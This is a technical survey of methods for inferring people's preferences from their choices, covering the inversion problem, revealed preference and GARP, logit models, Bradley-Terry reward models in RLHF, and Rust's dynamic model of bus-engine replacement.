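# Inferring the preferences and norms behind human decisions: methods, assumptions and limits

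## Why predicting a choice is not the same as understanding it

Much of what economists, psychologists and software companies know about people's wishes comes from watching their choices. An economist estimates how much drivers value a shorter commute from the tolls they pay, and a film service ranks its catalogue by what each subscriber has already watched. Choices are good evidence of what people want, but they are also affected by haste, habit, temptation, fatigue and error, and the record of a choice doesn't distinguish between these influences. Several fields have developed methods for inferring the preference, belief or standard behind a choice, and these methods make very different assumptions about how people decide.

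*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) named this difficulty and illustrated it with an imaginary "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and reorders food to match. The milk never runs out, and a sample sometimes arrives of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and until now has kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to.

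Nobody in this example has a bad motive. The maker sells pantries the way other firms sell fridges, and does well only if owners like theirs enough to buy another or tell their friends. The software also correctly predicts that the owner will eat the crisps. But it has only learned the owner's eating habits, when the maker had offered to learn the owner's preferences.

The paper defines an inversion problem as one where "the goal involves mental states not directly measured in behavioral data". In a pure prediction problem, the goal is to predict the behaviour itself. A power company forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity needs to know how much customers will use, not why. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suspect that inversion problems are more common, since they struggled to think of cases where behaviour transparently shows the mental state. That is weak evidence about frequency, because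 they were drawing on a literature that largely catalogues human error, and they grant that quick, automatic responses often serve people well.

They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander wants to know what is in the surrounding water but can measure only the delay between each pulse of sound and its echo. Multiplying the delay by the speed of sound in water and halving the result, since the sound travels out and back, gives the distance to an object. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo after four seconds means an object three kilometres away. But the speed varies with temperature, pressure and salinity, and a commander who assumes 1,450 metres per second will place the same object 100 metres too close. With more pings, the commander could measure the delay more precisely, but the error would remain. Only a better model of how sound moves through water would remove it.

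The sonar analogy makes psychological methods seem easier to test than they are. Engineers can test a sonar set on an object at a known distance, but psychologists have no known preferences against which to test their methods. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a note that no one can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

### Two recurring cases

Curation programs rank posts, products or films when there are too many for anyone to look through. They usually predict which items a user will engage with next from past clicks and likes, and put those at the top. That is enough if the company wants engagement. If it wants satisfied users, it also has to find out how engagement differs from liking, and most of the evidence on that comes from social media feeds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare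 the platform to a party host who refills empty bowls. The host is probably right to refill a bowl of salad, but a guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps may hope the host will put it somewhere else. In their mathematical model, the platform's only objective is its users' welfare, but it can still harm them because it assumes that they prefer whatever they consume.

The other case is the automation of expert judgement, such as reading X-rays, marking essays or screening job applicants. A program for reading X-rays almost always learns from what doctors said about earlier X-rays, rather than from facts about patients' bodies. Even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's opinion. So the program predicts what a radiologist would say about an X-ray under conditions like those in the training data, but the hospital wants to know what conclusion the radiologist's expertise supports. The two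 differ when the radiologist is tired, or leans towards a positive finding after a run of negatives. Researchers have measured such differences in radiologists and baseball umpires.

### The vocabulary of working backwards

A preference is a ranking of options, such as A above B. In the *revealed preference* tradition in economics, which dates back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, a person's choices define the ranking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead use the word for what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. The owner of the pantry chooses many crisps but would choose few after more deliberation, so their preference depends on which definition is used.

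Utility, which computer scientists call reward, is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. A belief is what the person takes to be true, and a choice is no less informative if the belief behind it is false. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) give the example of someone who wants a burger, believes there is a burger place down the street, and sets off. If the place closed last week, the walk still shows that the person wanted a burger. An observer would be misled only by assuming that the person knew about the closure. A norm is a shared rule about what one should or should not do, and it can lead people to act against their own preferences. For example, a guest may leave the last crisp in the bowl despite wanting it very much.

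A forward model is a stated account of how preferences, beliefs and errors produce choices. It runs from the mind to the behaviour, as the physics of sonar runs from the distance to the echo. Inference then runs it backwards, most often by Bayes' rule:

$$P(m \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here *m* is a hypothesized mental state and *a* is the observed action. *P(a | m)* is the likelihood, the probability that a person in that state would act that way, and it is calculated directly from the forward model. This can take a lot of computation. In *MindZero* (2026), a study of how software might infer a user's goals and beliefs as the user acts, it requires planning forward from every mental state under consideration. *P(m)* is the prior, how plausible the state was before anyone saw the action. *P(m | a)* is the posterior, how plausible the state is afterwards.

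People use priors so readily that they seldom notice them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that the student liked the small classes or the liberal arts, not that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet, although the choice fits both explanations equally well. According to the paper, the standard statistical model for learning preferences from choices lacks these priors and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

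### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose the pantry's designers consider two hypotheses about its owner and think them equally likely. In the first, the owner loves crisps and wants to eat as many as they do. In the second, the owner would rather eat few but cannot leave an open bag alone. Suppose also that both hypotheses imply a 95 per cent chance that a large bag within reach will be empty by the weekend. The designers update the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 0.95 divided by 0.95, or one. The odds therefore stay even, whether the designers observe one empty bag or a thousand. The pantry can predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether each bag will be emptied, but its designers still can't tell which hypothesis is true.

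The owner's own shopping from before the pantry came provides a different sort of evidence. Suppose someone who simply loves crisps picks the small bag on 20 per cent of trips, and someone who is trying to hold back picks it on 80 per cent. One small bag moves the odds from even to four to one in favour of temptation, and three in a row move them to 64 to one. Three shopping trips can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which a thousand empty bags could not do.

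Econometricians call this a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer under the assumptions made. The term goes back to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. He wanted to separate errors that come from small samples, which shrink as observations accumulate, from limits that remain even with infinitely many observations, as Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. Only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can relax those limits. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, applies this to forecasts, warning that two models can agree wherever data exist but disagree everywhere else, in which case no quantity of the same data will show which one is wrong.

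The pantry example uses both remedies. The shopping trips are new data, but the figures of 20 and 80 per cent are assumptions about how people with and without a self-control problem shop. An owner with a very small cupboard would leave the same receipts. Even if the designers establish that the owner who shops wants few crisps while the owner on the sofa wants many, they still have to decide which of the two the pantry should serve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of premise a normative assumption, a claim about what counts as the person's goal or mistake that cannot be inferred from observed behaviour. They imagine an observer who predicts a person perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn by watching, but still does not know what the person wants.

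Theory matters less to predicting choices as data grow. Ho and Griffiths review a 2015 contest to predict how people choose between gambles. With only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models from psychology and economics tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. When Peterson and colleagues later trained neural networks on more than 10,000 pairs, a network with no psychological theory built in outpredicted every existing theory, though a mixture of the classic theories matched it with far less data. But the theory-free network only turns a description of two gambles into a probability of choosing one, and it has no term for what either gamble is worth to the chooser. Choice frequencies don't reliably show this worth either. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a formal model of people who sometimes choose without deliberating, implies that an option they rarely pick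 from any menu on record need not be the worst one for them.

The missing term matters even to someone who only wants forecasts, once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales are little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol together left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon emissions. The forecast goes beyond the data, so it depends on the assumption that the owners choose rationally, and Manski's warning applies in full.

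Optimising several things at once, which engineers sometimes hope will solve the problem, does not help when the data leave out what the person wants. Route planners can trade a shorter drive against lower fuel consumption because, Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue, distance and fuel are both in the data. A pantry that balanced the amount eaten against cost and waste would still have no measure of how many crisps its owner wants to eat. Asking the owner would help, but the improvement would come from the owner's answer rather than from the balancing.

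### What a science of inversion would need

Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that psychology has many findings about how behaviour departs from intention, but few mathematical models of those findings. Psychologists can usually give the direction of an effect, for instance that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but anyone correcting for the effect needs to know its size.

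Impatience is an example of a psychological finding that economists turned into a formal model. Many people would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, yet would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 next Saturday. Psychologists had documented such reversals for decades before economists wrote down a model in which everything that is not immediate loses an extra, fixed share of its value. If that share is 60 per cent, $10 tomorrow feels like $4, so people take the $5 now. Next Saturday's $5 and next Sunday's $10 both lose the same share, so people prefer the $10. The model lets researchers estimate the share from data and work out which taxes or savings schemes would leave people better off.

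The paper says that machine learning entirely lacks a way to incorporate such models and solve the inversion person by person. This was slightly overstated even in 2023, since Armstrong and Mindermann had already cited work from 2015 in which Evans and colleagues inferred a person's biases and preferences together, though for a few specific biases. Two systems from 2026 approach the gap differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate preference model to each participant in two experiments of about 450 people, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, and let participants correct the model's inferences in plain language. The corrections improved its predictions of further choices, but this is still a test of prediction, and the underlying model of choice does not account for temptation or fatigue. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer the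 motives of 12 people from at least four days of their computer use. Participants rated actions based on the inferred motives as better at meeting their underlying needs. This system relies on whatever psychology the language model absorbed in training, so there are no magnitudes to check.

The 2023 paper proposes two ways to start, both of which add a different kind of data. The first is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it, so where clicks and comments diverge, the clicks are poor evidence of liking. Giving more weight to comments would reduce the error without removing it, since commenting is not perfectly deliberate either. Extrapolating to a fully considered choice requires a model of how quickly the error shrinks as behaviour becomes more deliberate. The second is to ask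 a small sample of people what they want and apply the answers to similar people. If 50-year-olds regret eating crisps and 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, a pantry can use that pattern for customers who were not surveyed. This works as long as the pattern stays stable and one accepts the normative assumption that a considered survey answer should count for more than what a person eats in an evening.

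Kleinberg and Mullainathan are confident that inversion will be imperfect, but they do not count this against it. They cite search engines as a precedent. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down, a habit that researchers measured by tracking eye movements. Engineers who allowed for this habit produced better rankings, though they knew very little else about what searchers were thinking. Where the evidence cannot identify a single mental state, they suggest reporting something like a "psychological uncertainty interval". Manski similarly notes that data too weak to determine a quantity may still put bounds on it. An automated pantry using this approach would keep ordering vegetables and leave the crisps order unchanged while more than one motive remained possible. But the interval covers only the motives its designers thought of. If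 they considered only love of crisps and weakness of will, it would not include the possibility that a teenage son was taking the crisps at night.

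## Inferring preferences from single choices

The simplest evidence about what people want comes from one-off choices, in which someone picks an option from a set and nothing later depends on the decision. Economists interpret such choices in two main ways. Revealed preference analysis assumes that every choice reflects what the person prefers and checks whether one stable ranking could explain them all. Random utility models allow choices to vary and estimate how much the options differ in value. Neither has a separate term for temptation or fatigue, so their effects end up in the estimated preference or in the noise.

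### Which purchases fit a single ranking

Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys one basket when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket they bought. If the shopper later buys the other basket when the first is still affordable, no strict ranking explains both purchases. Samuelson's weak axiom forbids such reversals between two baskets. Hendrik Houthakker extended it in 1950 to longer cycles, such as revealed preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A. Most researchers now use Hal Varian's version, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which allows ties but forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference.

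Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears on Monday, when apples cost 1 each and pears cost 2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

| Prices | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples 1, pears 2 | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday: apples 2, pears 1 | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper spent 5 and turned down a basket that cost 4. If more fruit is always better, the shopper must strictly prefer the Monday basket, since they could have bought the other one and spent the money left over on more fruit. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite, so the two purchases together violate GARP.

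Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases contains no such cycles, and so satisfies GARP, if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains it (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A function explains the purchases if each basket bought gives at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded. The function must be increasing because one that gives every basket the same utility would explain any purchases.

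The theorem also comes with a recipe. Write $x^t$ for the basket bought on day *t* and $p^t$ for that day's prices. GARP holds exactly when one can find a utility level $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each day, such that for every pair of days

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t)$$

The number $\lambda^t$ acts as the value of an extra unit of money on day *t*. The inequality limits how much better another basket can be, given how much more it would have cost that day. For the shopper above, Tuesday's basket would have cost 1 less on Monday, so $u^2 \le u^1 - \lambda^1$. Monday's basket would have cost 1 less on Tuesday, so $u^1 \le u^2 - \lambda^2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\lambda^1 + \lambda^2 \le 0$, which is impossible because both numbers must be positive.

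Now take a shopper who does the reverse, buying two apples and one pear when apples are cheap, and one apple and two pears when pears are cheap. Each purchase costs 4 and the other basket would have cost 5, so there is no conflict. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both values of money to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's construction then gives a utility function for *a* apples and *b* pears:

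$$U(a,b) = \min(a+2b,\; 2a+b) - 4$$

But the simpler function $U(a,b) = a \times b$ explains the same purchases. The two functions differ in how they rank baskets the shopper never had the chance to buy. Afriat's function gives five apples and no pears a utility of 1, and two apples and one pear a utility of 0, while the product gives them 0 and 2. So the two purchases don't show whether this person would accept a diet of apples alone. Data on purchases at other prices would help by narrowing the range of possible rankings, as long as we assume the shopper chooses without error.

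### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

Real purchases often violate GARP, and a single inconsistent choice is enough to do so. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how serious the violations are. The researcher shrinks every budget to a fraction *e* of what the person spent, and counts a rejected basket as worse only if it fits within the shrunken budget. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, a fraction of 0.9 leaves a budget of 4.5, and the rejected baskets at 4 are still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budget is exactly 4, so the person can like the two baskets equally without contradiction, and the index is 0.8.

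Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 as overspending. The product function above assigns a utility of 2 to both baskets, so on this reading the inconsistent shopper paid 5 each day for a basket worth no more to them than one costing 4, and wasted 20 per cent of the money. Other indices measure the same violation differently. One uses the amount a trader could gain by buying each basket on the day it cost 4 and selling it to this shopper on the day it cost 5, which is 2 out of a total spending of 10. Another counts the consistent purchases and gives a harsher score of one half, since one of the two purchases must be dropped.

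In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) measured the efficiency index for 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed every time. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal probability, at €0.25 a point. Putting more points into the cheaper account raised the average payout, and balancing the accounts reduced the risk.

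The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's contradictions. As a rough comparison, *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, a related experiment in which doctors divided money between themselves and others, simulated 25,000 people choosing at random and found an average of 0.60. The Dutch participants were much more consistent than that, but less consistent than the students and staff at Berkeley who averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 decisions.

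Choi and colleagues also found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. They concluded that the score measures an ability to make good decisions that carries over from the experiment to ordinary life.

A later study casts doubt on this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared their consistency in it with their consistency in two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The two were uncorrelated on all four indices used. Among 302 other customers who made choices about risk, sharing and food within one experiment, consistency scores correlated moderately across the three kinds of choice. The supermarket measure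 is rough, however. It uses the average price per kilo of the meat each shopper bought that month as the price they faced, so someone who switches from pork to beef appears to face a higher price. Measurement error may explain some of the missing correlation, but a general ability should have produced a stronger one than this.

### What a perfect score leaves open

People can get a perfect score while making choices that almost anyone would call mistaken. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put nearly all their points into the same account every time. This is perfectly consistent, since it maximises the points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, and the favoured account was often more expensive. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the index. The average fell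 from 0.881 to 0.733.

The mirror test works because the experimenters knew that the accounts were interchangeable and assumed that nobody could have a good reason to care which was which. That assumption is normative, and it is reasonable in the experiment. In a shop, the same pattern would look like brand loyalty, and the researcher would have no comparable grounds for calling it an error.

Consistency also doesn't show that a person has weighed their options. Someone who always splits the points so that both accounts hold the same amount will score 1 and look infinitely averse to risk, but they may just have found an easy rule for getting through 25 questions. Even worms with 302 neurons can choose consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applied revealed preference analysis to their feeding and found that they choose as if they were maximising utility.

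Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues point out that choices stay consistent if a hidden influence is constant, but may become inconsistent if it varies. A shopper with a constant weakness for crisps can therefore pass, while one whose weakness comes and goes may fail, even though the constant weakness may do more harm. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can draw conclusions about welfare from inconsistent choices.

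### Adding noise to utility

GARP makes no allowance for a commuter who takes the train three days out of four at the same fare and drives on the other day, except by calling the two options a tie. Random utility models instead give each option *i* a utility with a stable part and a random part:

$$U_i = v_i + s\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the stable value, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw, and *s* sets the size of the noise. The person picks whichever option has the highest total. Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for this work, showed that the model leads to a simple formula if the draws are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. In that distribution, the probability of a draw below *t* is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

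To derive the formula, first divide every utility by *s*, which doesn't change which option comes out on top. Suppose option *i* has drawn the value *t*. A rival *j* loses if its own draw is below $t + (v_i - v_j)/s$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{(v_j-v_i)/s})$. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all rivals lose is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of *t* itself, which is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and adding up over all values of *t* gives

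$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_j e^{(v_j-v_i)/s}\Big)dt = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(v_j-v_i)/s}} = \frac{e^{v_i/s}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/s}}$$

where the sum includes option *i* itself. This is the logit formula. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, measured in units of noise. Computer scientists call the same assumption Boltzmann or softmax choice, or noisy-rational choice.

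With two options, the formula gives the odds of choosing A over B as $e^{(v_A-v_B)/s}$. If a commuter takes the train 75 per cent of the time, the odds are three to one, so the train's value exceeds the other option's by ln 3, or about 1.10 units of noise. At 90 per cent, the odds are nine to one and the difference is about 2.20 units.

The formula does not specify the source of the noise. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce thought that choice was intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden assumed that each person chooses with certainty, and that the randomness reflects what the analyst doesn't know about them. So if 75 per cent of commuters take the train, a psychologist might conclude that each commuter wavers, while McFadden would say that the train is best for three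 quarters of them, given their tastes and circumstances. On McFadden's reading, nobody has made a mistake, and the "noise" includes real preferences that a planner should respect.

McFadden tested the approach on BART, a railway in the San Francisco area. Before it opened, his team surveyed commuters and estimated how they traded off time, cost and convenience. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. But McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. The accurate total is good evidence that the method can forecast demand, but much weaker evidence that the model had found the right preferences, since its errors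 seem to have offset one another.

### A large gap or a quiet chooser

The lead of 1.10 is measured in units of noise, and the size of that unit is unobserved. Suppose one commuter values the train 1.10 points more than the car and has noise of size 1, while another values it 2.20 points more and has noise of size 2. The ratio of lead to noise is 1.10 for both, so both take the train 75 per cent of the time, and observing more of their choices between train and car would not show which of them cares more.

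Choices alone can't identify the scale of the noise in a logit model, so analysts usually set it to 1. Bierlaire warns in *Logit with multiple alternatives* that the scale still exists. Fixing it does no harm for many purposes, because it cancels when one coefficient is divided by another. Suppose a logit model finds that each extra minute of travel lowers a commuter's utility by 0.1 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.5. The commuter would then pay 20 cents to save a minute, or 12 dollars to save an hour. If the noise were twice as large as assumed, both coefficients would double and the commuter would still pay 12 dollars.

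Analysts comparing people can mistake a difference in the noise in their choices for a difference in preferences. If one patient chooses the more effective treatment 90 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent, the first may care twice as much about effectiveness, or may have paid more attention to the questions. A model that fixes everyone's noise at 1 will show a difference in preferences either way. According to *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, the resulting bias can be very large. A review cited in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* found that most published studies of differences in health preferences did not control for differences in noise. Researchers can let the noise depend on observed factors, such as how complicated a question is or how late it comes in a survey,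 but they then have to assume that these factors affect only the noise and not the preferences.

### When a new option arrives

In the logit formula, the odds between two options depend only on those options' values, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives the example of people who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a bus then attracts a quarter of them, the model requires that half drive and a quarter walk, which keeps the ratio at two to one.

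This may be reasonable for a bus, but it fails for options that closely resemble each other. Suppose commuters split evenly between a car and a red bus, and the operator adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The logit formula predicts that a third will choose each. But those who liked the car would presumably keep driving, and the two buses would share the other half. The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. Anyone with an unrecorded reason to like the red bus, such as a stop outside their front door, has the same reason to like the blue one. In 1960, Gerard Debreu raised an objection of this kind to an earlier model of Luce's.

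The nested logit model relaxes the assumption by grouping similar options. A parameter *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how independent the noise is within a group, and the group as a whole competes with a value of

$$V_{\text{group}} = \lambda \ln \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{group}} e^{v_j/\lambda}$$

with values measured in units of noise. If the car and both buses have a value of 0, the group's value is *λ* ln 2. At *λ* = 1 the buses together get two thirds of the commuters, as in the ordinary logit. At *λ* = 0.5 they get about 59 per cent, and as *λ* approaches 0 their share falls to one half. Analysts can estimate *λ* from data, but they have to decide on the groups themselves. Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised a check in 1984: re-estimate the model with some of the options left out, and see whether the results shift. If independence holds, they should stay about the same.

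All of these models treat each choice as complete in itself. Rawat and Rust describe those for choices with later consequences as dynamic versions of these models.

### Learning a reward from raters' comparisons

Companies that build chatbots use the two-option logit to teach them what people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. The company trains a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a number, to match these picks, and then tunes the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train the reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

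$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and *r* is the reward. This is the logit formula with two options and the noise scale set to 1. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so the right-hand side is the probability that the preferred response still scores higher after noise is added to both rewards. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability across all comparisons. This is maximum likelihood, the method McFadden used for commuters. If 75 of 100 raters prefer one response, the best-fitting gap in reward is again 1.10.

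The method therefore has the same confound between scale and noise, which can affect how the finished chatbot behaves. Suppose 90 per cent of raters pick the better of two cooking answers, but only 60 per cent pick the better of two medical answers because they find medicine hard to judge. The fitted reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, even if the medical answers differ more in quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how companies tune the chatbot to raise its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. A smaller gap weighs less against that penalty, so the tuning will improve the medical answers less.

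The formula also assumes that all raters share one reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One common extension gives each rater a separate consistency parameter, so that careful raters count for more. But this extension assumes that each rater is equally consistent on all topics, and it treats raters who disagree with the majority as noisy. It also assumes that the noise is symmetrical, so it can't account for an error that most raters share. For example, if most raters tend to favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

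Disagreement among raters can produce patterns that no single reward function fits. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three responses the same reward. It then predicts an even split on every pair, as if the choices came from one indifferent person rather than three people with firm views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a "social-choice assumption" once raters differ, because fitting a single reward function amounts to a rule for combining their preferences, whether or not its designers intended one.

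Collecting more comparisons would not necessarily reveal the disagreement. If half of a large group ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, raters split evenly on every pair. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. A company that collects one comparison from each rater cannot tell these two groups apart, although B is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of a third of the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Asking each rater to rank A, B and C would distinguish the two groups, because everyone in the first group would put B second.

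## Inferring preferences from sequences of choices

A maintenance manager who replaces a bus engine spends thousands of dollars now to avoid repairs and breakdowns over the next few years. To an observer who looks only at this month's costs, the decision seems like a mistake or a preference for buying engines. To interpret it, the observer needs a model of what the manager expects to happen and how much he or she cares about those future outcomes. Economists have built such models, called dynamic discrete choice models, since the 1980s. Computer scientists have worked on the same problem since 2000 and call it inverse reinforcement learning. According to Rawat and Rust, the two fields started independently and arrived at very similar mathematics.

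### When to replace a bus engine

The standard example in economics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied about ten years of records, with monthly odometer readings for 162 buses and the date of every engine replacement. The main analysis covers the 104 most recently bought buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. Engines lasted about five years and 200,000 miles on average, but Zurcher replaced one at 82,400 miles and left another until 387,300.

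Rust modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the bus study |
|---|---|---|
| State *s* | The situation the person is in | Miles since the last engine replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 |
| Action *a* | What the person can do | Keep the engine or replace it |
| Transition *p(s′ \| s, a)* | The chance of each next state | How far a bus travels in a month; a replacement resets the mileage to zero |
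| Reward *r(s, a)* | What this month is worth | Minus the running costs and, after a replacement, minus the price of an engine |
| Discount factor *β* | The weight on next month's reward relative to this month's | Fixed at 0.9999, or at 0 for a manager who ignores the future |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Someone who wants the largest discounted total of rewards should follow Bellman's equation, in which *V(s)* is the value of being in state *s*:

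$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

If running costs rise with mileage, this equation implies that Zurcher should never replace an engine below a certain mileage and should always replace it above that mileage. The mileages at which he actually replaced engines varied far too much to fit this rule. Rust explained the variation by assuming that Zurcher knew things the records left out, because adding random errors to the decisions would have contradicted the premise that Zurcher was optimising. For example, a driver might report that an old bus was running smoothly, or every service bay might be full. The model represents these influences as a shock *ε(a)* that Zurcher sees and adds to the reward of each action.

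Rust gave the shocks the same Gumbel distribution that McFadden had used for commuters. He also assumed that, given a bus's mileage, this month's shocks don't help predict next month's mileage or shocks. This assumption, called conditional independence, makes the model much easier to solve, but it rules out a bus with a lasting defect that causes trouble every month.

### From rewards to choice probabilities

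Let *Q(s, a)* be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing as well as possible afterwards, leaving out this month's shock. Zurcher picks the action with the highest *Q(s, a) + ε(a)*. This is the random utility model again, with *Q* in place of the stable value of an option, so the logit formula applies:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

To find *Q*, we need the average value of arriving in a state before seeing its shocks, which is the expected maximum of *Q(s, a) + ε(a)*. The chance that every one of these totals falls below *x* is a product of Gumbel probabilities:

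$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)})}\big)$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, moved along by the logarithm of the sum. If we subtract a constant (about 0.577) from each shock so that it averages zero, the expected maximum is exactly that logarithm. Substituting it for *V* gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

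It is "soft" because the logarithm of the sum is a little higher than the largest *Q*. In this model, a person gains this difference by being able to respond to shocks.

A much simpler bus company shows how the equation works. A new engine costs nothing to run for a month and is then worn. A worn engine costs 1 a month to run, or the manager can pay 3 to have a new one next month. The discount factor is 0.9, and all amounts are in units of noise. Write *V* for the value of having a worn engine. A new engine is worth 0.9*V*, since it will be worn a month later, so

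$$V = \log\big(e^{-1+0.9V} + e^{-3+0.81V}\big)$$

The solution is *V* = −7.62, and the manager replaces a worn engine in 21 per cent of months. A manager who ignored the future would compare 3 with 1 and replace it in 12 per cent. An observer who saw the 21 per cent and wrongly assumed that the manager ignored the future would infer that an engine costs 2.31 instead of 3.

### The nested fixed point algorithm

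Estimation starts from the choices and looks for the rewards that best explain them. Rust's procedure works as follows.

1. Estimate the transitions by counting. The newer buses stayed in the same mileage band in 30 per cent of months, moved up one band in 69 per cent, and moved up two in 1 per cent.
2. Guess the price of an engine and how fast running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess. One way is to start from any values of *Q*, put them into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by *β* or less, so the process always converges to the same answer.
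4. Use the logit formula to calculate how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be under the guess.
5. Adjust the guess to make those decisions more probable, and return to step 3. Stop when no adjustment helps.

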